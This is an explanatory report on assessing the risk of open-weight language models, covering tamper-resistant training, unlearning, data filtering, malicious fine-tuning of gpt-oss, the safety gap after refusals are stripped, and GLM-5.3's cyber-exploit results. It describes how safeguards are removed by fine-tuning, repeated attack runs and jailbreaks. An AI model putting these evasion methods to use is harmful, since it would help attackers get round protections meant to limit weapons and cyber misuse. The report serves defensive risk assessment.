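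A defence that fails against attackers may still reduce the harm a model does after harmless training. One method, CRL, lowered the average harm score after harmless training from 0.35 to 0.26, but after malicious training the score was 0.85 with or without it. An assessor who had only one of these results might dismiss CRL as worthless or assume that it also protects against attackers.

### Training a model to resist tampering

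Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced a method called TAR. In its main use, the developer first suppresses the model's knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, then puts the model through simulated attacks and adjusts the weights so that the suppression still holds afterwards. The developer also trains the model on harmless material to preserve its other abilities.

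Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attacks, some of them up to 5,000 steps long, and concluded that it was the first method to withstand such testing. The abstract of the published version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims resistance only to "hundreds of steps", which would still be a large improvement on refusal training.

Later tests were much less favourable. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Tamirisa and colleagues had protected with TAR. Its worst harm score after tampering was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. But its general test score before tampering was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

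Hossain and colleagues also built TAR and six other defences into three models. Their version of TAR reduced the average harm score after malicious training from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Four other defences ended within 0.04 of the unprotected score on the two models for which the researchers report that comparison. The remaining two cut the Llama models' general ability scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, and the models still gave harmful answers after tampering. Few people would use a model this weak, so a developer could hardly count such a defence as a practical safeguard.

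These results concern refusals, for which Tamirisa and colleagues had reported only a marginal benefit from TAR. They are weaker evidence about whether TAR achieves its main purpose of suppressing knowledge.

The defences did better when the attack was weak. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and to training data that was only 2% harmful, then tuned two defences against it. One of them, Booster, cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only to 0.41 on another. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82. The weak attack resembles what happens when a company accidentally trains on data containing a few harmful examples. A risk assessment might give tamper-resistant training some credit for protecting against such accidents, if the developer has tested it on the model in question.

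### Removing knowledge from a trained model

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold harmful knowledge, while unlearning is meant to remove it. A common approach is to train the model so that its internal activations become close to random noise on harmful text and stay unchanged on everything else. The first stage of TAR works this way, as does RepNoise (Rosati et al., 2024). Rosati and colleagues reported that a model with RepNoise still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after an attacker had trained it on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

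Researchers often test unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons. Random guessing gives a score of about 25%. The TAR model scored about the same on the biology questions, which seemed to show that it had lost the knowledge.

Qi and colleagues tested whether the protected models had really lost the harmful knowledge by training them on material that did not contain it. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions. With TAR, training on texts that the method was designed to leave alone largely restored the biology score. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, so both methods had hidden it without removing it.

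A risk estimate depends heavily on whether knowledge is missing from a model or merely hidden. To teach a model something it has never learned, an attacker has to find accurate texts on the subject. If the knowledge is merely hidden, training on any convenient text may restore it, and someone could even do this by accident. The UK AI Security Institute says people can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning within minutes, using dozens of training examples.

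### How durability claims go wrong

The developers of these defences had tested them, in some cases against many attacks. To find out why the results had looked so good, Qi and colleagues repeated the tests with small changes. For RepNoise, they kept the original model, software, data and settings but let the order of the training examples vary between runs. They did five runs at each of three learning rates. At two of those rates, the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as the same model without the defence.

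They did the same with three of the original attacks on TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. Each attack produced a score above 60% in at least one of the five new runs, close to the model's score before TAR. The original figures came from single runs of attacks whose results vary a great deal. They fell within the range of the new results, so there is no reason to think anyone misreported them.

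An attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result. For example, if each run had a 30% chance of success, the defence would probably hold in a single test, but five independent runs would give the attacker an 83% chance of breaking it.

Averages can mislead in a similar way. The main results for TAR averaged all 28 attacks, although in the biology tests 20 of the 28 were the same kind of training on the same data with different settings. If a defence withstood 27 attacks and failed completely against one, its average success rate would be 96%, but an attacker who knew which attack worked would succeed every time. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that one variant of the training largely broke TAR, but they did not emphasise this in their claims about security.

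Test results also depend on how researchers ask the questions. When Qi and colleagues changed the format of the biology questions and read the model's full answers, the score of an early version of TAR rose from about 25% to more than 45%, without any tampering. A later version fixed this weakness, but it reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions, did worse on a wider range of ordinary tasks, and sometimes complied with harmful requests that the unprotected model would have refused.

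Qi and colleagues examined only two defences and found that TAR did make some attacks less reliable. They advise limiting each claim to the attacks tested. They compare this with the rating of safes, where a TL-15 label means a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar statement about a model would give the kinds of tampering, the number of runs, the time and data the attacker had, and the loss of general ability.

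Such a statement should cover more than further training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves may have easier ways around its safeguards that leave the weights unchanged. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of malicious training examples, but that the best result other researchers have confirmed for methods applied after the main training is far lower, at several hundred steps.

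### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by removing documents on a dangerous subject from the data before training, so that the model never learns the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. A language model compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the simplest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a more selective version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final phase and restored many of them, which reduced the share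 removed in that phase to 4.96%. The researchers estimate that running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

A model could score 46% on the original WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers kept only the 868 questions that three other language models couldn't get right from the answer options alone. In a second test, with 1,076 questions, the model had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives.

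On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of malicious training on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times what the other defences they tested could resist. Harmless training did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit-breaking, an unlearning method they used for comparison.

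This is the best evidence of durability for any of the safeguards discussed here, but O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps, so a longer attack might have succeeded. The attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or roughly $100 at an illustrative price of $3 an hour per chip. Computing cost would not protect a model of this size, although attacking a larger one would cost more. The main obstacle is finding enough suitable text, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much this would hold attackers back.

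The safeguard also fails if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such texts itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could also have searched directly, so the model would add little. This is plausible for a single fact in one abstract, but less convincing for a long project, in which a model might save months by combining information from many papers. Casper and colleagues note that nobody seems to have tested whether large models that lack training in a subject are worse at finding and using information about it on complex tasks.

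Adding circuit-breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods covered different weaknesses. But no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding training on documents containing false information about biological threats. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and in some cases the models' scores on the threat questions went up.

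Filtering may also work less well for other models and subjects. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to match the best models of similar size, and larger models that learn more from each document might need stricter filters. Casper and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. From the research so far, they conclude that filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers a whole scientific or engineering field, but not when it targets narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. Cybersecurity is particularly difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

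A developer also has to choose the filter before training begins. If tests later show that it missed something important, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch, which may be too expensive for a large model. An assessor should therefore ask for test results that show the filter's effect on the finished model, and not accept a description of the filter as evidence.

### What developers say they use

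Casper and colleagues examined which of these measures developers report. In October 2025 they chose the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released general-purpose models that year. They then read the documentation for each organisation's most popular model or model family.

| Measure | Models whose documentation mentions it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Selection of training data for safety | 6 |
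| Tamper-resistant training | 0 |
| Tests of the model after tampering | 1 |
| Release in stages | 0 |
| Methods for tracing copies of the model | 0 |

The shortest of the six mentions of data selection, for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, are one to three sentences long, and the longest is a dedicated section for IBM's Granite 3.3. Some concern data for later safety training, which is a different measure from filtering the main training data and probably less durable. Only gpt-oss had tampering tests, which OpenAI described in a separate paper. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video models. They found mentions of selecting data for safety for two of them, and no mention of the other measures for any.

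Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may use a safeguard without reporting it. They recorded only whether the documentation mentioned a measure, not how well it worked. Their survey is now a year old and leaves out models released in 2026. But an assessor who relies on public documents can't give credit for an unreported safeguard, and for most of the surveyed models the documents would support very little credit.

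### How much credit each safeguard deserves

| Safeguard | Credit against accidents and casual misuse | Credit against determined attackers | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Some, where products keep them on | None | How many products keep them, and how well they work there |
| Refusal training | Some, until further training weakens it | Almost none | Tests before and after ordinary fine-tuning |
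| Tamper-resistant training | Some, if tested on the same model | A short delay at most | Repeated attacks of several kinds by outsiders, with scores for general ability |
| Unlearning | Some, though harmless training may undo it | A short delay at most | The same, plus a test of whether unrelated training restores the knowledge |
| Filtering of training data | Considerable, in the filtered field | Some, if the missing texts are hard to find | Tests of the finished model after long malicious training and with texts supplied |

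The UK AI Security Institute takes a similar view. It considers the two most important measures for open-weight models to be training data selection, which reduces the risk, and audits, which measure the remaining risk by giving the auditor full access to the model and letting them tamper with it.

To use these results in a risk estimate, an assessor has to convert training steps into the time an attacker would need. In the invented evasion-time example, a model without safeguards adds 64.3 units of harm a year. If every attacker had to spend 17 hours undoing a safeguard, the added harm would fall only to 64.0. If filtering added 20 weeks for each attacker to collect the missing texts and train the model on them, it would fall to 21.5. Most of the filter's benefit therefore comes from the difficulty of getting the texts, so the assessor needs evidence about that difficulty as well as about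 the model.

The figure of 21.5 units also holds only if every attacker does the work separately. If one person restores the missing knowledge and publishes the result, everyone who can find that copy no longer needs the 20 weeks, and the added harm rises again to more than 60 units.

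## Testing an open-weight model in the form an attacker could give it

An assessor can judge a closed model in the form its users get, with its classifiers, bans and refusals in place, because attackers have to use that form too unless they steal the weights. Attackers who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals, train it on new material, connect it to new tools, and then use whichever version helps them most. The assessor therefore has to estimate how dangerous the model could become after such changes.

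*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier developers of open-weight models, including Google and Meta, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are little help in predicting what happens once someone removes the refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

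A worst-case evaluation has to be limited to what an attacker could feasibly do, because an attacker with unlimited money could train a dangerous model from scratch and would not need the release. Testers therefore assume an attacker with a particular amount of money, skill, data and time, build the most dangerous version of the model that this attacker could make, and measure what it can do. The result depends on those assumptions.

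Developers of closed models can use tampering tests too. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) recommends them for models that customers can fine-tune and for models whose weights might leak. It also reports that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of new attacks that change only the prompt, so tampering could reveal weaknesses that a developer's red team has not yet found.

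### What a model can do once it stops refusing

The simplest change an attacker can make is to remove the refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by researchers at FAR.AI, provides a way to measure the effect. The safety gap is the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a released model and the same model without its safeguards. Effective dangerous capabilities are a model's ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. A public set of dangerous questions with correct answers would itself be a hazard, so the researchers estimate this ability indirectly:

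E = c × a

where c is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, a is its accuracy on a test of related but mostly harmless knowledge, and E is the estimate of effective dangerous capabilities. For biology, they measured c with 283 harmful requests written by a language model, and a with the WMDP questions. The safety gap is E for the stripped model minus E for the released one.

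The tests covered five Llama-3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion. The released Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology requests. Training on 51 examples could be enough to remove the safeguards, and compliance after removal reached as much as 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

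The safety gap therefore grows with model size. If the smallest and largest Llama models both complied with 95% of requests after losing their safeguards, their scores would be 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the released versions scored below 0.05 whatever their size. An assessor who tested only those versions would have seen almost no increase in danger from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

The trend is more reliable than the individual scores. Random guessing gives 25% on WMDP, so a model that knew nothing but complied with 95% of requests would still score 0.24. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero changes the two scores to 0.38 and 0.76, which makes the growth steeper. Even the 0.38 may partly reflect a strategy of always choosing the longest answer. The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and the researchers warn that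 this may overstate the danger. They tested only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

A model can have a small safety gap because its released version already complies with many harmful requests. Llama-3.3-70B complied with far more of them than the other Llama models before anyone had tampered with it, which makes its gap smaller but doesn't make the stripped version less dangerous. A risk estimate should therefore use the stripped model's score. The gap shows how much of the danger a test of the released version would have missed.

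Attackers can also remove the safeguards without making the model much weaker. Doing so by further training made the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses for larger models. But another method, which needed no training and less computing, left the quality of the answers almost unchanged.

### Training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible

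Removing refusals exposes the capabilities a model already has, but an attacker might also train it to gain new ones. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could, a process they called malicious fine-tuning. They tested biology and cybersecurity, two of the three categories of severe risk that OpenAI tracks. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because the model was not close to the level that concerned OpenAI and they thought extra training was unlikely to change that.

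Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective training methods.

The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges, in an environment where it could run commands and search the web. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology also with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.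 The biology comparison used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

The training made a large difference on some biology tests. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had created training data for that task. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it was one point ahead of o3 on one and behind it on the other three. External tests with SecureBio were less reassuring, because the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

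After gpt-oss was trained on hacking challenges, its scores on professional-level cybersecurity challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and neither model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools and stopping too early, rather than from gaps in hacking knowledge. The training did not correct these problems.

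OpenAI had asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach what it calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It had also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and answered no to the first question. On the second, OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. This argument depends on the choice of baseline. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release.

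Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker with little money could probably have obtained much of what the well-funded one did. That may not hold for other models. Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted gains because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively. A less thoroughly trained model would leave more for attackers to improve, so its developer could not assume that malicious fine-tuning would have as little effect.

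### What the study could not rule out

OpenAI answered the first question by comparing the fine-tuned model with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model was on average no more capable than o3. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement, describes o3 as close to the High threshold in biology. o3 had already exceeded expert baselines on three of four tests. OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

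Outsiders therefore can't tell how far below the threshold gpt-oss was. The gap may have been very small, because SecureBio's tests put the fine-tuned model level with o3 and some of the study's results had margins of error of several percentage points. o3 had also matched a leading team of virologists on a written test, although the later trial with novices gives some reason to think that such scores overstate practical help.

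METR's review was narrow because OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR to judge whether it should release the model. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR lists eight as implemented, including only two of the six additional tests it suggested, and considers its request for clear criteria for High partly addressed.

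Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that someone with more or better data might have got further. Their training sets were small and left out some skills, and the cybersecurity data, for example, included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used fairly simple tools around the model, and earlier research had found that better tools can improve performance.

An attacker might also train gpt-oss on biological material that OpenAI had left out. Before training the model, OpenAI filtered out harmful documents and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore get few quick gains from training gpt-oss on more biology. But the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving ordinary biology data. It provides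 much less evidence about the documents the filter removed entirely, and the researchers say that restoring those might increase the model's capabilities.

Repeated attempts are another way to get more from the same model. To estimate their effect on the professional hacking challenges, Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula

S = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where S is the share of challenges solved after k tries, p the success rate of a single try, and α a measure of how much each new try adds. If α is 1, the tries are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes. In an invented example with p at 20%, seven independent tries would be enough to solve at least 75% of the challenges, but with α at 0.5 it would take 39. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to reach 75%. They thought this many failures would deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on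 a live system, but could be practical for a well-funded one searching published software for flaws. With a downloaded model, the second attacker can fail hundreds of times without the developer seeing any of it.

The study also left out anyone with more resources than it assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and publishes its own version, though it might not intend any harm. The researchers could not test methods that did not yet exist, either. A copy of gpt-oss downloaded in 2025 can be modified in 2028 with any technique invented by then, so a pre-release test gives the worst case only for the methods its testers had.

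### Who might modify the model

Developers should describe the attacker they are assuming before they start testing, because this assumption has a large effect on the result. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares describing the attacker in advance to the plan that medical researchers write before a trial. Without such a plan, a developer could see the results and then decide that only the attackers who failed matter. Wallace and colleagues specified their attacker's skill, infrastructure, access to data and budget, but set no time limit.

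A rough division by resources shows which version of a model an assessor should test for each group.

| Person or group | What they could do | Effort needed | Version to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Use the released model or a product built on it | None | Released model, and copies after harmless fine-tuning |
| Novice attacker | Download a copy that someone else has stripped | Finding the file | Stripped model |
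| Hobbyist with some technical skill | Remove the refusals | A few dozen examples and modest computing | Stripped model |
| Skilled, well-funded team | Add specialist training and tools | Up to several million dollars | Model after malicious fine-tuning |
| Large company or state | Retrain the model extensively on new data | More than the gpt-oss study assumed | Model after extensive retraining, which the gpt-oss study did not cover |

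An assessor can't treat these groups separately, because the less capable can use what the more capable publish. Once someone removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, everyone who downloads it can skip that work. NTIA warned in 2024 that this would limit the value of safeguards in open-weight models. Since copies of many models without their safeguards are already online, the novice in the second row has the same model as the hobbyist in the third, and the assessor should credit both with the same capability.

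A similar problem arises with specialist training, but it is less certain that anyone will publish the result. If m groups are able to make a more dangerous version, and each independently has a chance g of publishing it, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − g)^m

If each capable group independently has a 10% chance (g) of publishing a modified model, the chance that at least one does (P) is 19% for two groups and 88% for twenty. Thousands of people can remove a model's refusals, so a copy without them is almost certain to appear for any popular model. Far fewer can spend a million dollars on training. Criminals who spent that much might keep the model to themselves, because sharing it would help their rivals and attract attention. A company or university that had trained it for legitimate research would have more reason to publish it.

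The invented evasion-time example shows how much this could matter. A novice with a model without safeguards needs 40 weeks, and the model adds 64.3 units of harm a year. Suppose a skilled team could train a version that cuts the work to 30 weeks. If the team published it at the start of the year, the added harm would rise to 108.2 units. The expected added harm is then

64.3 + P × 43.9

which comes to 72.6 units with two capable groups and 102.9 with twenty. An assessor who tested only the stripped model would report 64.3 in both cases.

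### How much the cost of computing protects

The largest models are harder to modify and run, which could keep some attackers out. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, argues that the risk of deliberate misuse of frontier models therefore comes mainly from well-resourced groups. It also notes that one modified copy can reach many users. These points can both be true, because people who download a published modified copy don't have to modify the model themselves but still have to pay to run it.

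FAR.AI's researchers ran into the hardware limit with the Llama model that has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 810 gigabytes, and their eight H100 chips together hold about 640, so their toolkit could not modify it. Instead, they used further training to remove the safeguards from a compressed version that needs about half the space. They could not apply their other method, which takes less computing power, to that version, so the result for the largest model in their study relies on training alone. They think that support for compressed models could eventually extend the toolkit to models with more than a trillion parameters. Model size is therefore only a temporary obstacle to people with some engineering skill.

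Someone who downloads a stripped copy of a large model still has to pay to run it. At the earlier illustrative price of $3 an hour per chip, renting eight chips costs $24 an hour. The novice in the evasion-time example makes 200 requests over 40 weeks. If each request took an hour, the total would be $4,800, well within the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice attacker. Running the chips 40 hours a week over the same period would cost $38,400, which is above that limit. Computing costs therefore do little to stop someone who needs a few hundred answers, but they can restrict someone who needs the model to work continuously or try the same task hundreds of times.

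A novice may not need to rent chips, because companies can host open-weight models and charge for their use. If a host offered a version with its safeguards removed, people who couldn't set it up themselves could use it. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point recommends extending legal or policy obligations to these hosts. Such obligations could restore some monitoring of customers who use a hosted copy, but they would not affect anyone who ran the model privately.

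Computing costs can lower m, the number of groups able to add dangerous capabilities to a very large model, and so make a dangerous published version less likely. They can also reduce the number of people who use a model for long, automated cyberattacks. But an assessor should give them little credit for stopping people from asking questions of a copy whose safeguards someone else has already removed.

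### How many developers run these tests

Few developers have published tests of this kind. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had evaluated their models after removing the safeguards. Meta had said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but had not reported its methods or results.

A larger review suggests that the practice has remained rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) argues that developers and evaluators still rely on methods designed mainly for closed models, which fail to account for the particular risks of open weights. It proposes "proportional evaluation" standards for open-weight models and compares them with how developers evaluated 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met the standards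 numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

The review by Paskov and colleagues covers many more models than the earlier survey of ten developers by Casper and colleagues, and six more months of releases. The two studies are not fully independent, because Stephen Casper worked on both. Failing the standards does not show that a model is dangerous, since a small or weak model might pose little risk even after an attacker had trained it. But it does mean that for most open-weight families an assessor can't simply take a worst-case result from the developer. The released model's refusal rate is not a substitute, so the assessor has to test a stripped copy, or use someone else's results from a model of similar capability and widen the range of the estimate to allow for the differences.

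## Choosing the baseline for added risk

A worst-case test shows how dangerous an open-weight model could become in an attacker's hands. It doesn't show how much the release would change, because attackers may already have tools that help them nearly as much. The marginal risk of a release is

M = R(release) − R(baseline)

where R(release) is the expected yearly harm if the developer publishes the model, and R(baseline) the expected yearly harm in the situation chosen for comparison. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for assessing open models around this difference. They define marginal risk as the misuse risk that open models add beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. Those comparisons can give very different answers, so an assessor has to choose a baseline and justify it.

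### The six steps, applied to software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, judge how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. In February 2024 they applied these steps to the use of AI to find software flaws and concluded that open models added little risk. That assessment is worth repeating for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) launched in August 2026.

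To identify the threat, an assessor says who would misuse the model, with what resources and how. Kapoor and colleagues list individual hackers, small groups and state-backed attackers. They warn against treating all cyber risks as one, since a risk such as malware writing needs its own analysis. After someone finds a flaw, an attack still requires an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the software do what its owner forbids. The threat here is a small criminal group that lacks the skill to build exploits.

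Much of the cyberattack risk existed before language models. Attackers have long used fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, and free testing kits such as Metasploit. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. They layer their protections, search their own software with the same tools and pay outsiders who report flaws.

The evidence on what open models add has changed most. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open models. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's later tests, the open model GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic offered only to selected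 defenders, succeeded in 56 of 410, a difference that chance could easily explain. In another test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, did so in none. If the two models were equally good, all four successes would go to the newer one about 6% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

Testers other than Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, also found the model strong. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called it the most capable open-weight model so far for cybersecurity tasks. Irregular, the company that supplied Anthropic's test environment, saw it complete three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. These results measure what the model can do in isolated tests,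 not how many criminals use it.

Defenders can use such models too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues the systems that stopped one attack could fend off millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk assessment non-profit, calls this overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His point matters most for organisations that are slow to install repairs, since they remain exposed to a known flaw until they install the repair.

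The 2024 conclusion that open models add little risk depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on better models not greatly favouring attackers. Once Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights, attackers and defenders have the same model, and defenders keep an advantage only through closed models that attackers can't use. The 2024 conclusion therefore doesn't apply to GLM-5.3.

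The framework doesn't always favour release, even on the evidence available in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, and could run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier misuse studies and judged the analysis incomplete in six. Those six may still be right, but they can't establish on their own that open models raise the risk.

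### How the answer changes with the baseline

The invented evasion-time example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A novice with a stripped copy of a new open-weight model needs 40 weeks, which leads to 67.7 units of harm a year. The earlier figure of 100 weeks without AI can represent a novice with an ordinary search engine. Suppose the work would take 140 weeks without the internet and 50 weeks with a stripped copy of an older open-weight model.

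| Baseline | Weeks needed | Yearly harm in the baseline | Harm the new release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and no internet | 140 | 0.5 | 67.2 |
| Web search | 100 | 3.4 | 64.3 |
| Equally capable closed model with safeguards | 70 | 15.1 | 52.6 |
| Older open-weight model, stripped | 50 | 41.0 | 26.6 |
| Equally capable open-weight model, stripped | 40 | 67.7 | 0 |

Comparing AI with web search measures what AI adds overall. The trial with 153 novices made this comparison, as did two studies from early 2024 cited by Kapoor and colleagues. Those two studies found that language models did not significantly increase access to information for biological attacks. Comparing an open-weight model with a closed version of the same model measures the effect of publishing the weights instead of selling access.

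The baseline for a release decision should be the world in which the developer does not publish the model. Attackers in that world can choose among all existing tools and will tend to use whichever helps them most. If the older open-weight model is available, the release adds 26.6 units. Counting 64.3 units would attribute to the new model harm that the older one already makes possible.

### When a closed model is a fair baseline

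A developer might argue that its open-weight model adds nothing because a closed model is just as capable. This is true only to the extent that attackers can get past the closed model's safeguards. In the invented example, if evasion takes v weeks and v is no more than 60, the open-weight release adds

M = 67.7 × (1 − e^(−v/20))

M is zero if attackers can evade the safeguards immediately, 3.3 units if evasion takes one week, 26.6 units if it takes 10 weeks and 52.6 units if it takes 30 weeks. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safer, and recommend examining how well those releases' defences work.

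SaferAI's 2026 comparison of GLM-5.2 with two closed models shows why assessments need to measure capability and access separately. SaferAI gave the models tasks in offensive cybersecurity and in dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. Papadatos concluded that the most capable models are not necessarily the ones that pose the most risk.

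For these tasks, an attacker would not have needed to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards, so its evasion time was close to zero. Opus 4.7's refusals are harder to convert into a baseline, because they show that someone who asks directly gets little help, but not how long a determined attacker would take to get past them. The refusals also left SaferAI without a complete cyber score for Opus 4.7, so its estimate of the gap in cyber capability between the two models must rest partly on other evidence.

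Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 come closer to measuring evasion. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. But an attacker who wanted Claude's help would try attacks suited to Claude, so these failures don't show that its safeguards can't be evaded.

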